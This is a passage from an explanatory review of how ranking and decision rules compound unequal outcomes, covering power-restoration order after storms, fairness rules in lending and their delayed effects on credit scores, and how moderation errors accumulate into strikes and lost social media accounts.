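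The number of requests depends on how many homes have lost power and how many residents report it. Suppose 100 homes lose power in each of two neighborhoods. In one, 30 households file a request. In the other, fewer people know about the city's reporting service, and only eight households file one. A crew that follows a ranking by number of requests goes to the first neighborhood first, although the need is the same in both. Unless something changes how people report, the same neighborhood will come first after the next storm.

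Jiang and colleagues attribute the low number of requests from disadvantaged communities to limited awareness of how to file one. But their comparison doesn't show how much of the longer wait came from the ranking. Areas with few requests may also have had fewer residents or different damage, and sending crews to dense areas first could have produced a similar pattern. The ranking could also start a sampling loop if people who wait for days decide that filing requests is pointless, but the researchers didn't test for this.

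### A system that learns the repair order

Jiang and colleagues built a system that predicts how long repairs will take in each area, then chooses which area the crew should visit next. Past requests could bias both steps. Poorer areas file fewer requests, which leaves fewer records of past repairs there and makes the predictions less certain. A standard learning program tends to favor choices with more certain outcomes, which could again put richer areas first.

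To counter this, the system predicts a range for each repair time and adjusts the ranges separately for low-, middle- and high-income areas. It is designed so that each group's ranges contain the true repair time in about 90% of cases. In tests, the ranges for low-income areas were 11.4% to 15.0% narrower than those from two standard methods.

The system then uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many repair sequences in simulation and learns which ones score best. A sequence scores well if the average outage is short, but loses points if outages differ too much between any two income groups. The Wasserstein distance measures this difference. It is roughly how many hours, on average, one group's outages would have to change to match the other's. Jiang and colleagues set the limit at 8.

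They simulated repairs in 55 areas of Tallahassee using the city's 2018 records.

| Repair order | Average outage (hours) | Largest gap between income groups |
|---|---|---|
| The city's actual order | 57.5 | 17.3 |
| Nearest area first | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| Least total travel and repair time | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| A learning method from delivery routing | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| The system of Jiang and colleagues | 45.8 | 8.7 |

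Compared with the city's actual repair order, the new system made the average outage 20.44% shorter and reduced inequity by 49.87%. Compared with the delivery method, the best alternative, the reductions were 3.60% and 14.19%. The delivery method had no fairness limit, yet it achieved more than four-fifths of the new system's reduction in inequity. In this simulation, the city could have made outages both shorter and more equal mostly by planning its repairs better.

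The new system's average gap of 8.7 still exceeded its own limit of 8. The system also handles each storm separately, so an area that waited longest after one hurricane gets no extra priority after the next. A running tally of waiting times would give it that priority.

### Two optimizers from 2026

In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of helping the area that waits longest by simulating the first 24 hours after a disaster on a small model grid with six broken lines and ten repair workers. The lowest-cost plan concentrated on areas with more demand and left one low-demand area, which had no generators of its own, without power for 17 hours. A "max-min" plan, which makes service in the worst-served place as good as possible, reconnected the low-demand area after ten hours. However, some customers elsewhere lost more power in the evening under this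 plan, and the total cost was 52.4% higher.

That increase is large partly because the cheapest plan left little demand unserved. The model counts each megawatt-hour of unserved demand as a $2,000 loss, and the total cost rose from about $14,700 to $22,400. One cheaper compromise cost only 8.64% more than the cheapest plan and closed about 43% of the gap between the cheapest and max-min plans in service to the worst-served place.

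Mao and colleagues also show why the order of repairs matters so much. An area that has been without power for 17 hours can receive at most 7/24 of its daily service, even if the company gives it full power for the rest of the day. Once areas are connected, the company can still direct scarce power to the most vulnerable people among them. The researchers tested this too, but they gave each place a random vulnerability score, so their results can't show how real poor neighborhoods would fare.

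*Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, July 2026) redraws the territories of five repair crews to even out waiting times. Assigning each crew the area nearest its depot gave one crew 116 failures to repair and another 58. Balancing the number of failures expected in each territory narrowed this range to between 86 and 95.

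The effect on waiting times was much smaller. The longest wait fell by about seven minutes, from 4.545 to 4.429 hours, while the shortest rose by about 12 minutes, from 3.99 to 4.191 hours. The method more than halved the gap, but mainly by making the best-served customers wait longer. It also relies on records of past failures. If those came mainly from customers' reports, neighborhoods that report less would seem to need fewer crews.

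### What field studies have found

The risk threshold, the standard restoration order and the ranking by requests are fixed rules. The programs by Kody, Mao, Dehghani and their colleagues are optimizers, which compute a new plan from each day's data or each new set of failures. Only the system by Jiang and colleagues learns from experience, and they have tested it only in simulation. It is unclear whether any utility uses a learning system for these decisions. The field studies of outages measure the combined effect of weather, equipment and existing practice, so they can't show what a learning system would do.

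Two studies of power outages appear to conflict, particularly on race. Ganz and colleagues studied how long counties in nine southeastern states waited for power to return after eight hurricanes between 2017 and 2020, accounting for wind, flood risk, population and the peak number of customers without power. *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events* (An and Kim, 2025) used 18 months of daily data from California, Texas and Georgia, and covered wildfires, heat and cold as well as storms.

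Two other studies used satellite images of lights at night. Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, looked for places that went dark in February 2021, when Texas grid operators cut power to customers to prevent a total collapse of the grid. Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, covered 30 hurricanes in 18 states from 2012 to 2024. They examined separately whether a place lost power, how much of its light it lost and how quickly the light returned.

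In *Racial and Economic Disparities in Electric Reliability and Service Quality*, Pradhan and Chan (2024) studied Xcel Energy's Minnesota customers from 2017 to 2022, using the company's own figures on outages of 12 hours or more and on disconnections for unpaid bills.

| Study | Unit of comparison | Income or poverty | Race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | 588 counties | Outages 6.1% (about 170 minutes) longer for each tenth of the scale of socioeconomic vulnerability | No significant link |
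| An and Kim | ZIP codes | More severe outages in low-income areas | More severe outages and slower restoration in minority areas |
| Shah and colleagues | Census block groups, mostly under 2,000 people | Higher-income areas more likely to lose power | Minority areas 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power as mainly white ones |
| Pradhan and Chan | Census block groups, about 1,250 people on average | More long outages in poorer areas | More long outages in areas with more people of color |
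| Lim and colleagues | Census tracts | Vulnerable areas slightly less likely to lose power and slightly slower to recover | Outages 3.47 percentage points more likely for each tenth of the minority-status scale; no clear link with recovery |

*Frozen Out*, an early UMass Amherst announcement about the Texas research, reported that areas with a high share of minority residents were four times as likely to lose power. The journal article's range of 1.5 to 3 times is the better figure to use.

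### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different aspects of outages. Ganz and colleagues compared restoration times after allowing for how many customers had lost power. Lim and colleagues found the clearest racial gap in who lost power, which a comparison of restoration times could miss. For example, suppose one neighborhood loses power in eight storms and another in four, and every outage lasts ten hours. Restoration times would be the same, but the first neighborhood would go 80 hours without power and the second 40.

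Comparing whole counties can also hide differences between neighborhoods. For example, two counties might each be half Black and half white, with crews in both restoring power to the white neighborhoods after 40 hours and to the Black neighborhoods after 60. Ganz and colleagues measured the time until fewer than 5% of a county's customers lacked power, which would be 60 hours in both counties. Comparing the counties would show no link with race, even though Black residents waited 20 hours longer in each. The researchers caution that their results on race are imprecise and don't show that the true effect is zero.

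Those two differences can explain much of the apparent conflict, but not all of it. An and Kim found slower restoration in minority areas, whereas Lim and colleagues found only a weak tendency in that direction, which could be due to chance. The two studies covered different events and states, and they measured recovery differently. Satellites detect outdoor light, including street lamps and shop signs, so they can miss a home that is still without power. Clouds can also hide the ground, and they covered 37% to 68% of the image on each of the four nights Shah and colleagues studied.

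Both satellite studies suggest that richer areas were somewhat more likely to lose power. But Lim and colleagues also found slightly slower recovery in areas with more socioeconomic vulnerability, and the hurricane study by Ganz and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. These findings are compatible because a poorer area can have fewer outages and still wait longer for power to return.

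The studies also suggest different causes and remedies. An and Kim found little evidence that greater exposure to hazards or past underinvestment explained the disparities, which suggests the cause may lie in how companies restore power. Lim and colleagues argue that a fairer repair order would not be enough, because the gap begins before repairs do. Stronger lines, underground cables and tree trimming might do more to close it. They found the gap in outages even among areas served by the same utility in the same storm, so differences between companies can't fully explain it. But the gap shrank by about 80% when they accounted for tree cover and paved surfaces. Those features could be an alternative explanation for the gap, or they could be part of how segregation led to weaker infrastructure.

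In Texas, being near a hospital, fire station or other critical facility reduced the chance of losing power by about 16%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this was too little to explain the racial gap. Pradhan and Chan stress that their results don't establish a cause or imply deliberate bias by grid planners.

### Do the same places suffer repeatedly?

The evidence that some kinds of neighborhoods fare worse on average is stronger than the evidence that the same neighborhoods suffer each time. Ganz and colleagues came closest to measuring a cumulative burden. They used their model to estimate each county's total outage time over the eight hurricanes, then estimated it again as if every county had average socioeconomic vulnerability. The first estimate was at least six hours longer than the second in 101 counties, most of them highly vulnerable, and at least six hours shorter in 89 counties,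 most of them less vulnerable.

More vulnerable counties had longer outages in seven of the eight hurricanes, but the link was statistically significant in only two. In the eighth, Hurricane Isaias, more vulnerable counties tended to have shorter outages.

The 30-hurricane study also suggests that outages are concentrated. About half of the 39,467 census tracts in the storms' paths had no detectable outage, while the rest averaged about 2.6 each. Some of this concentration must reflect where hurricanes strike. Lim and colleagues found that areas with more minority residents lost more light in 29 of the 30 storms, but bright city areas have more light to lose. When the researchers measured the loss as a share of each area's normal light, the overall link disappeared.

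In an average year, about 11 of every 1,000 households in Xcel's data had six or more outages, and 23 had at least one that lasted 12 hours or longer. Disconnections can add to the burden on the same neighborhoods. Each one follows a simple rule about unpaid bills, but they were more common in areas with more people of color, even when a pandemic ban had reduced the total. Xcel publishes these figures as three-year averages for small areas, so they can't show whether the same households lose power year after year.

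## Can fair-looking loan decisions leave a group worse off over time?

A lender can often narrow the approval gap between two groups without losing much accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested several credit-scoring models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A simple statistical model produced an impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized group, even though it ignored sensitive characteristics, and a more accurate neural network produced 0.58. Reweighing the training data raised the ratio to 0.85, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

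These figures describe one moment, so they don't show what happens later to the additional people who get a loan. A loan helps only if the borrower can repay it. Someone who fails to repay can end up with a lower credit score than someone the lender refused, so a rule that increases a group's approvals can lower the group's average score.

### How a loan changes a group's average score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modeled one round of lending to two groups. The model has five steps:

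1. Each group has its own distribution of credit scores, which gives the share of its members at every score.
2. Each score corresponds to a chance of repayment, which is higher for higher scores.
3. The lender picks a cut-off for each group and lends to everyone above it.
4. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same.
5. The change in the group's average is the sum of these changes divided by the number of people in the group, including those who got no loan.

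In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. If a borrower's chance of repayment is p, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan leaves the borrower's expected score unchanged when p is two thirds. It raises the expected score by 18.75 points when p is 0.75 and lowers it by 15 points when p is 0.6.

The lender has a different break-even point. If it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, it needs a repayment chance of at least 0.8. It will therefore refuse applicants whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 0.8, although a loan would raise their scores on average.

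Liu and colleagues assume that a lender needs a higher chance of repayment to make a profit than a borrower needs to avoid an expected drop in score, because the lender can lose the whole amount lent but gains only the interest. Under this assumption, they prove that a lender who maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score. The assumption could fail for a very expensive loan. A lender that lost only $1,000 on a default would break even at a repayment probability of 0.5, and could profit from loans that damage the borrowers' scores.

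As a lender approves more of a group, starting with the highest credit scores, the average change in the group's scores first grows and then shrinks. It peaks when the cut-off reaches the borrowers' break-even point, the score at which a loan is expected to leave a borrower's score unchanged. Further loans reduce the gain to zero and then push the group's average score below where it started. Liu and colleagues call the three possible outcomes improvement, stagnation and decline.

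### How a fairness rule can cause a decline

Suppose that 1,000 people from Oakdale and 100 from Millbrook apply to this lender.

| Chance of repayment | Oakdale applicants | Millbrook applicants | Expected score change per loan | Lender's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 700 | 20 | +52.5 | $500 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 28 | +18.75 | −$250 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 0 | +7.5 | −$500 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 52 | −93.75 | −$2,750 |

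To maximize profit, the lender approves only the people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 70% of Oakdale's applicants and 20% of Millbrook's. The cheapest way to achieve demographic parity is to keep Oakdale's approval rate at 70% and raise Millbrook's to match, which requires lending to 22 people with only a 25% chance of repaying.

Under equal opportunity, loan rates have to match only among people who would repay. In Oakdale, 630 of the 840 people who would repay get loans, or 75%. In Millbrook, 52 people would repay, so the lender has to lend to 39 of them. It can do this by lending to the 48 people whose chance of repaying is 0.75 or more.

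| Rule | Millbrook loans | Change in Millbrook's average score | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.5 | $360,000 |
| Equal opportunity | 48 | +15.75 | $353,000 |
| Demographic parity | 70 | −4.9 | $292,500 |

With about 65 loans, Millbrook's average score would stay flat. Equal opportunity does best here on average, but of the 28 extra borrowers it brings in, about seven default and lose 150 points each.

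Millbrook can improve and still fall further behind Oakdale. Oakdale's average rises by 36.75 points under all three rules, which widens the gap by at least 21 points. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) describes a similar problem with accurate lending. Wealthy people can often repay from other income if an investment fails, so a bank that lends only to them will make few errors. People from poorer families then never get the chance to invest.

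The size of the groups matters too. If Oakdale had only 500 applicants, the lender would lose less by approving 48% of each group than by approving 70%. Demographic parity would then raise Millbrook's average by 15.75 points. Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can lead to overlending when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population.

Equal opportunity can also cause a decline. If every applicant in Millbrook had an even chance of repaying, the lender would have to approve 75 of them to reach 75% of those who would repay. Half of the borrowers would default, and the group's average would fall by about 28 points.

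Requiring a lender to reach the same share of would-be repayers in each group can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 people in Millbrook had a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other 70 had a 0.1 chance. A profit-seeking lender would lend to the 30 and reach 79% of those who would repay, a larger share than in Oakdale. To equalize the shares at the lowest cost, it would cut Millbrook's loans from 30 to about 28. Liu and colleagues trace this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

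They suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender maximizes the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting its own loss of profit. In the first Millbrook example, the lender would make the same 48 loans that equal opportunity happened to produce. But it would need to know how loans change scores.

### The simulation with real scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, usually called the FICO data. The sample shows the distribution of scores among Black and white consumers and how often people at each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. It doesn't show how a loan changed anyone's score, so the 75-point rise and 150-point fall are the researchers' assumptions.

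When a default cost the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit-seeking had similar effects on that average and did not lower it. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. The lender then needed a repayment chance of about 0.91 to break even on a loan, so it approved fewer people overall, and demographic parity didn't push lending to Black applicants as far.

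A fairness rule is more likely to help a group if the lender systematically underestimates the group's scores, because the lender then starts by lending that group too little. An auditor who sees only the approval rates can't tell whether a group's low rate reflects this error or a lower chance of repayment.

### What happens over many rounds

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models repeated loan decisions until each group's share of qualified people, such as those able to repay, stops changing. In the model, a loan can give people a "leg-up", for example by paying for training, or reduce their motivation to become or stay qualified.

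For example, consider a lender that always approves 60% of the qualified people in a group and 20% of the unqualified. Assume that loans give a leg-up:

- An unqualified person has a 50% chance of being qualified in the next round after a loan, and a 20% chance after a refusal.
- A qualified person has a 90% chance of staying qualified after a loan, and a 70% chance after a refusal.

The group's share of qualified people settles at 59%. If the lender instead approves 80% of the qualified and 40% of the unqualified, the share settles at 70%. But if loans and refusals had the opposite effects, the more generous policy would lower the final share from 67% to 59%.

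This is why the same fairness rule can have opposite results. Zhang and colleagues analyzed two groups whose members respond differently to decisions. The range of scores among qualified members is the same in both groups, as is the range among unqualified members. If the leg-up is stronger than the loss of motivation, both demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the final gap between the groups, or at least don't widen it. If the loss of motivation is stronger, neither rule narrows the gap and both can widen it. These proofs apply when the process can settle in only one state.

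Fairness rules can also prevent equality that would have emerged without them. If two groups would eventually become equally qualified under a profit-seeking lender, but their scores reflect qualification differently, either rule leaves them unequally qualified.

When Zhang and colleagues ran their model on the FICO data with a leg-up effect, demographic parity generally produced more equal groups than equal opportunity did. In the 2018 simulation, demographic parity caused the harm, but the two models make different assumptions about people who can't repay. With a leg-up effect, getting a loan makes even these people more likely to be qualified later. The 2018 model assumes that their credit scores fall by 150 points if they get the loan and don't change if they are refused.

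The FICO data can't show which assumption is right because they don't record how people respond to lending decisions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these responses are "extremely hard to measure" and that small changes in them can reverse some conclusions.

### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

In tests on past data, a fairness rule normally costs the lender money. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026) examines under what conditions that cost disappears after borrowers' scores have changed.

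Our lender breaks even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repayment, so that loan earns nothing on average. But if repaying it raises the borrower's chance to 85%, the next loan has an expected profit of $250. The borrower has an 80% chance of repaying the first loan, so making it creates an expected future profit of $200. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. A policy that lends slightly below the break-even point can therefore leave the lender with a more profitable pool of applicants.

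In the paper's model, the lender chooses a fairness weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much fairness counts relative to its own costs. The result depends on the kind of fairness:

- "Rawlsian" fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, tries to improve the result for the worst-off group. It never lowers any group's approval rate. If approving disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than refusing them would, very low fairness weights are a poor choice. Some higher weight then leaves both the lender's cost and the measure of fairness at least as good, and improves at least one of them.
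- "Egalitarian" fairness tries to close the gap between groups and can do so by refusing more people in the advantaged group. The same result then requires the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group to exceed its loss on the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other.

The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants based on the FICO data. A default cost the lender five times as much as a repaid loan earned, and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. Unlike in the 2018 simulation, a refusal also lowered the applicant's score, by 50 points. With Rawlsian fairness, the lowest weight worth choosing depended on how much repayment raised a score.

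| Rise after repayment | Lowest fairness weight worth choosing | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | About 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 points | About 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 points | About 0.27 | About 550 |

A lender that ignored fairness would set the cut-off for Black applicants at about 655. The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases.

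Under egalitarian fairness, with a rise of 75 points, the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. As the weight approached 0.4, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so the lender lost more profit on them than it gained on Black applicants.

These comparisons include only the lender's costs after scores have changed, not its losses on the first round of extra loans. Lower costs later therefore don't prove that the policy pays for itself.

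A lender can also gain from harm to borrowers if it measures its performance by accuracy, which counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. Suppose an applicant has a 48% chance of repaying, so refusing them would be a mistake 48% of the time. The lender approves the loan, the borrower defaults, and their chance of repaying a later loan falls to 20%. Refusing them would now be a mistake only 20% of the time, so the lender looks more accurate because the borrower is worse off.

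The researchers simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raised a score and a default lowered it by 150 points. A higher fairness weight improved the lender's accuracy but reduced Black applicants' average chance of repayment. When the researchers counted only gains and losses on approved loans, the lender's apparent benefit disappeared. A lender that reports better accuracy after adopting a fairness rule should therefore also report what happened to its borrowers.

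### Thin files and unknown repayments

The models assume that a credit score predicts repayment equally well in both groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested this on the US credit files of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They measured how well a widely used score distinguished mortgage applicants who later defaulted on a debt from those who didn't. The score performed 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes than for the rest.

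About half of each gap came from the contents of people's files. Scores are less reliable for people who have "thin" files (few accounts or few years of borrowing), have defaulted before, or have had only one type of loan. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking, the score's performance was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

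A noisy score can hurt applicants who would be good borrowers. Suppose two people have credit files that suggest a 0.90 chance of repayment, and the average for applicants like them is 0.75. One has a long file, so the lender might give the file 80% of the weight and the average 20%, for an estimate of 0.87. The other has a thin file, so the lender might give it only 30% of the weight, for an estimate of 0.795. If the cut-off is 0.8, only the first person gets a loan.

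Blattner and Nelson tried to reduce the gap in accuracy by training separate models for different groups, giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in the training data, and using machine-learning methods with 219 variables. None of these changes meaningfully reduced the gap, and neither did adding records of payday loans, which traditional credit files often omit. The remaining gap was largest among people with no past defaults, possibly because less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

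Blattner and Nelson then estimated that if scores were equally precise for each group, the gaps in mortgage approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the increase in approvals for minority applicants would come from lenders rejecting fewer people who were worth lending to.

Blattner and Nelson used two methods to get around the problem of selective labels:

- They checked whether refused applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, within two years.
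- They studied borrowers who were only just approved. US banks tend to lend more shortly before regulators examine how well they serve local communities, so the extra loans give some indication of how applicants near the cut-off perform.

The two methods gave similar results, which strengthens the finding about noisy scores. But a person may pay a car loan and a mortgage differently, so the first method can't show exactly what a refused applicant would have done.

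Blattner and Nelson argue that unequal access to credit leads to unequal credit files later, which they call "credit score hysteresis". In this feedback loop, a refusal would keep a person's file thin, and the thin file would make the next refusal more likely. They have strong evidence that a thin file makes refusal more likely, but they didn't measure how much a single refusal reduces a person's later access to credit.

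*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten quarters of lending in which the lender learned only from loans it had approved. It compared this standard approach with four alternatives, three of which made some extra loans to applicants whose prospects were uncertain. The fourth made no extra loans but also counted the expected gains and losses on applications it refused.

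When recorded repayments were moderately biased against the minority group, the fourth alternative narrowed the gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit. The three that made extra loans performed much like the standard approach. When the data had no bias, the fourth earned slightly less.

Lee and colleagues used only artificial data, so they knew who would have repaid. A real lender using this method would have to rely on its model's predictions for the people it refused. It could detect errors in those predictions only by making some loans to check them. But if it lent at random to applicants whose repayment was uncertain, two similar people could get different answers, which may conflict with discrimination law.

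### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

All three FICO simulations use the same 2003 data, so they don't independently confirm one another. The scores also predate the 2008 financial crisis and many changes in how lenders assess applicants. Even if the distribution of scores were the same today, the results would depend on the assumed gains and losses.

In the first Millbrook example, demographic parity lowers the group's average score by 4.9 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the same loans would raise the average by 14.25, and an auditor would reach the opposite conclusion about the policy's effect.

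The assumed effect of a refusal on a borrower's score matters just as much. If a refusal leaves the score unchanged, a loan improves the expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, as in the 2026 FICO simulation, a loan leads to a higher expected score than a refusal whenever that chance is above 44%. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application may lower a real credit score, but only slightly compared with a default. A deduction of 50 points therefore seems large for the immediate effect, though it could represent the slower harm of being kept from building a credit history.

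The models also assume a single lender. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data had at least one other kind of credit, and about half had a car loan. Most applicants who were refused a mortgage could therefore still build a credit record elsewhere. A refusal may do more harm to someone applying for a first loan, who has no other account.

Competition also weakens a lender's reason to take a chance on new borrowers. In the earlier example, a loan at the break-even point creates $200 in expected future profit, but the lender receives it only if the borrower comes back. If a rival makes the next loan, the rival earns that profit even though the first lender took the risk of default. Fairer lending could then be profitable for lenders as a whole but not for any lender acting alone.

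## How do small moderation errors turn into lost accounts?

A lender usually makes one decision about each application, but a social media platform can make one about every post and may keep a count of the posts it removes. Removing an acceptable post, a false positive, may do the user little harm at the time. But if the error also goes on the user's record, a few more like it can lead the platform to close the account.

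### From a score to a disabled account

Moderation often starts with a classifier, a program that estimates whether a post breaks a rule. Google's Perspective, for example, gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024), the score is roughly the share of users who would call the text toxic, and 0.8 is a common cut-off for removal.

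A removal can lead to a strike, which is a mark on the user's record. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Counting strikes* that it considers the severity of the violation, its context and the age of the post. For most violations, a post more than 90 days old doesn't earn a strike, but for more severe ones the limit is four years. If Meta removes several posts at once without a separate notice for each, it may count them as a single strike. Every strike expires after one year.

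On Facebook, Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives these penalties for most violations:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | A warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for one day |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for three days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for seven days |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

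These rules don't set a fixed number of strikes for closing an account. Meta's *Disabling accounts* says that after five strikes a user may face more 30-day restrictions or lose the account, depending on how severe and frequent the violations are. That conflicts with the table, in which 30-day restrictions begin at ten strikes.

Meta counts strikes on Instagram too, but the penalties differ. According to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, the company temporarily stops Instagram accounts that break its rules from broadcasting live but doesn't temporarily suspend them. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so an Instagram user may notice little before losing the account.

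Meta can disable an account without a series of strikes if the user commits one very serious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. It may also act on other signals, such as a user liking or saving posts that break the rules.

If an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and deletes the strike. For several policies, users can also erase a first strike by completing a short lesson. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that millions of users have removed strikes this way.

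Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's earlier rules quickly led to month-long blocks, even for minor or accidental violations. Gizmodo reported that Monika Bickert, then in charge of Meta's content policy, said the company was relaxing those rules "in part because we know we don't always get it right".

### Why a twofold gap grows

Suppose two users each write 100 acceptable posts in a year. Each post has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly removed for the first user and a 1% chance for the second. Each wrongful removal brings a strike, and the third strike closes the account. If the errors are independent, the first user has a 1.4% chance of losing the account and the second has a 7.9% chance, so doubling the error rate makes losing the account more than five times as likely.

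The gap grows because the second user is about twice as likely to get each of the three strikes. If errors were extremely rare, that user would be about eight times as likely to lose the account (2 × 2 × 2). The ratio here is 5.6 because some of the second user's extra errors would come after the account had closed.

| Strikes that close the account | First user's risk | Second user's risk | Ratio |
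|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 63.4% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 26.4% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 7.9% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.016% | 0.34% | 22 |

Raising the strike limit lowers both groups' risk of wrongly losing an account but widens the ratio between those risks. With 100,000 users in each group, a limit of three would wrongly close about 1,400 accounts in the first group and 7,900 in the second. A limit of five would wrongly close about 16 and 340. The second group would be much better off under the higher limit, although an auditor who looked only at the ratio would think the system had become less fair. The higher limit also gives people who do post abuse more chances.

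The four-fifths rule would not flag this problem. Under the three-strike limit, 98.6% of the first group and 92.1% of the second keep their accounts, so the impact ratio is 0.93, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The number of posts matters as much as the error rate. If the first user wrote 200 posts instead of 100, their risk would rise from 1.4% to 8.0%. A group that posts more can therefore lose more accounts even if the classifier is equally accurate for everyone.

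When strikes expire, old errors stop counting against users. Suppose both users keep writing 100 posts a year for three years. If strikes never expired, their three-year risks would be 19% and 58%. If the platform cleared all strikes at the end of each year, the risks would be 4.2% and 22%. Under Meta's rule, in which each strike lasts a year from its own date, the risks would fall in between, because strikes from before and after the new year could still count together.

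Appeals help in the same way if they succeed before the third strike. If both users got half of their wrongful strikes removed in time, their one-year risks would fall to 0.2% and 1.4%. But if the second user got only a quarter removed, perhaps because the appeal form was in a foreign language, that user's risk would be 4.0%, or about 19 times the first user's.

An appeal may achieve nothing if the same program decides it. The Oversight Board warned against appeals that rerun the same automated process on the same inputs. Many people complained to the Board that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Even a successful appeal may not undo all the damage. In a public comment to the Board, one user said Meta reversed a false accusation of child exploitation on Facebook but left the linked Instagram account disabled.

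These figures assume that errors are spread evenly among a group's members. Suppose instead that a group has an average false positive rate of 1%, but all the errors fall on the tenth of its members who often use a word that the classifier misreads. Those members then have a false positive rate of 10%. With a three-strike limit, nearly all of them lose their accounts within 100 posts. If the limit were raised to five, almost 98% of them still would.

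### Which acceptable posts get flagged

Classifiers do misread some words in this way. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They had no access to the programs, so they sent more than five million queries built from four collections of texts and compared the answers with the texts' known labels.

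The five moderation services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. Hateful texts often mention the groups they attack, so a classifier trained on them can learn to associate those groups' names with hate. All five wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech), reclaimed slurs, and content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

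The audit shows which texts are at risk of being removed by mistake, but not which users are. A white user who writes about racism may trigger the same error as a Black user. If Black users write about racism more often, they will have more acceptable posts removed, but how many more depends on what people post. The versions listed for OpenAI's and Google's own services also date from 2023, so newer classifiers may perform differently.

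It can be hard to say what counts as an error when a post contains a reclaimed slur. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities how posts used a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed, and whether they would report each post as hate speech. The study covered three slurs, with 100 posts for each.

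The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement scores for the three slurs were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Telling them to assume that a member of the community had written the text hardly improved agreement. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments the annotators made when they assumed that an outsider had written the text. A platform using those scores would therefore tend to treat members of the community as outsiders.

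The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through networks for people who work in AI, so they don't claim that it represents the wider communities. The disagreement still makes any single false positive rate for such posts doubtful, because annotators would differ on which strikes were wrongful.

Even a perfect classifier could burden some users more than others. Habibi and colleagues took five million political tweets from the US and removed those that scored above 0.8 for toxicity. This changed the mix of subjects about as much as deleting four of 67 topics at random, while removing tweets at random had no such effect. People discuss some subjects more angrily than others, so a rule against toxic language removes more of the discussion of those angrier subjects. In the same study, having a language model rewrite toxic tweets in milder words preserved more of the original mix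 of subjects.

### Abuse that stays up

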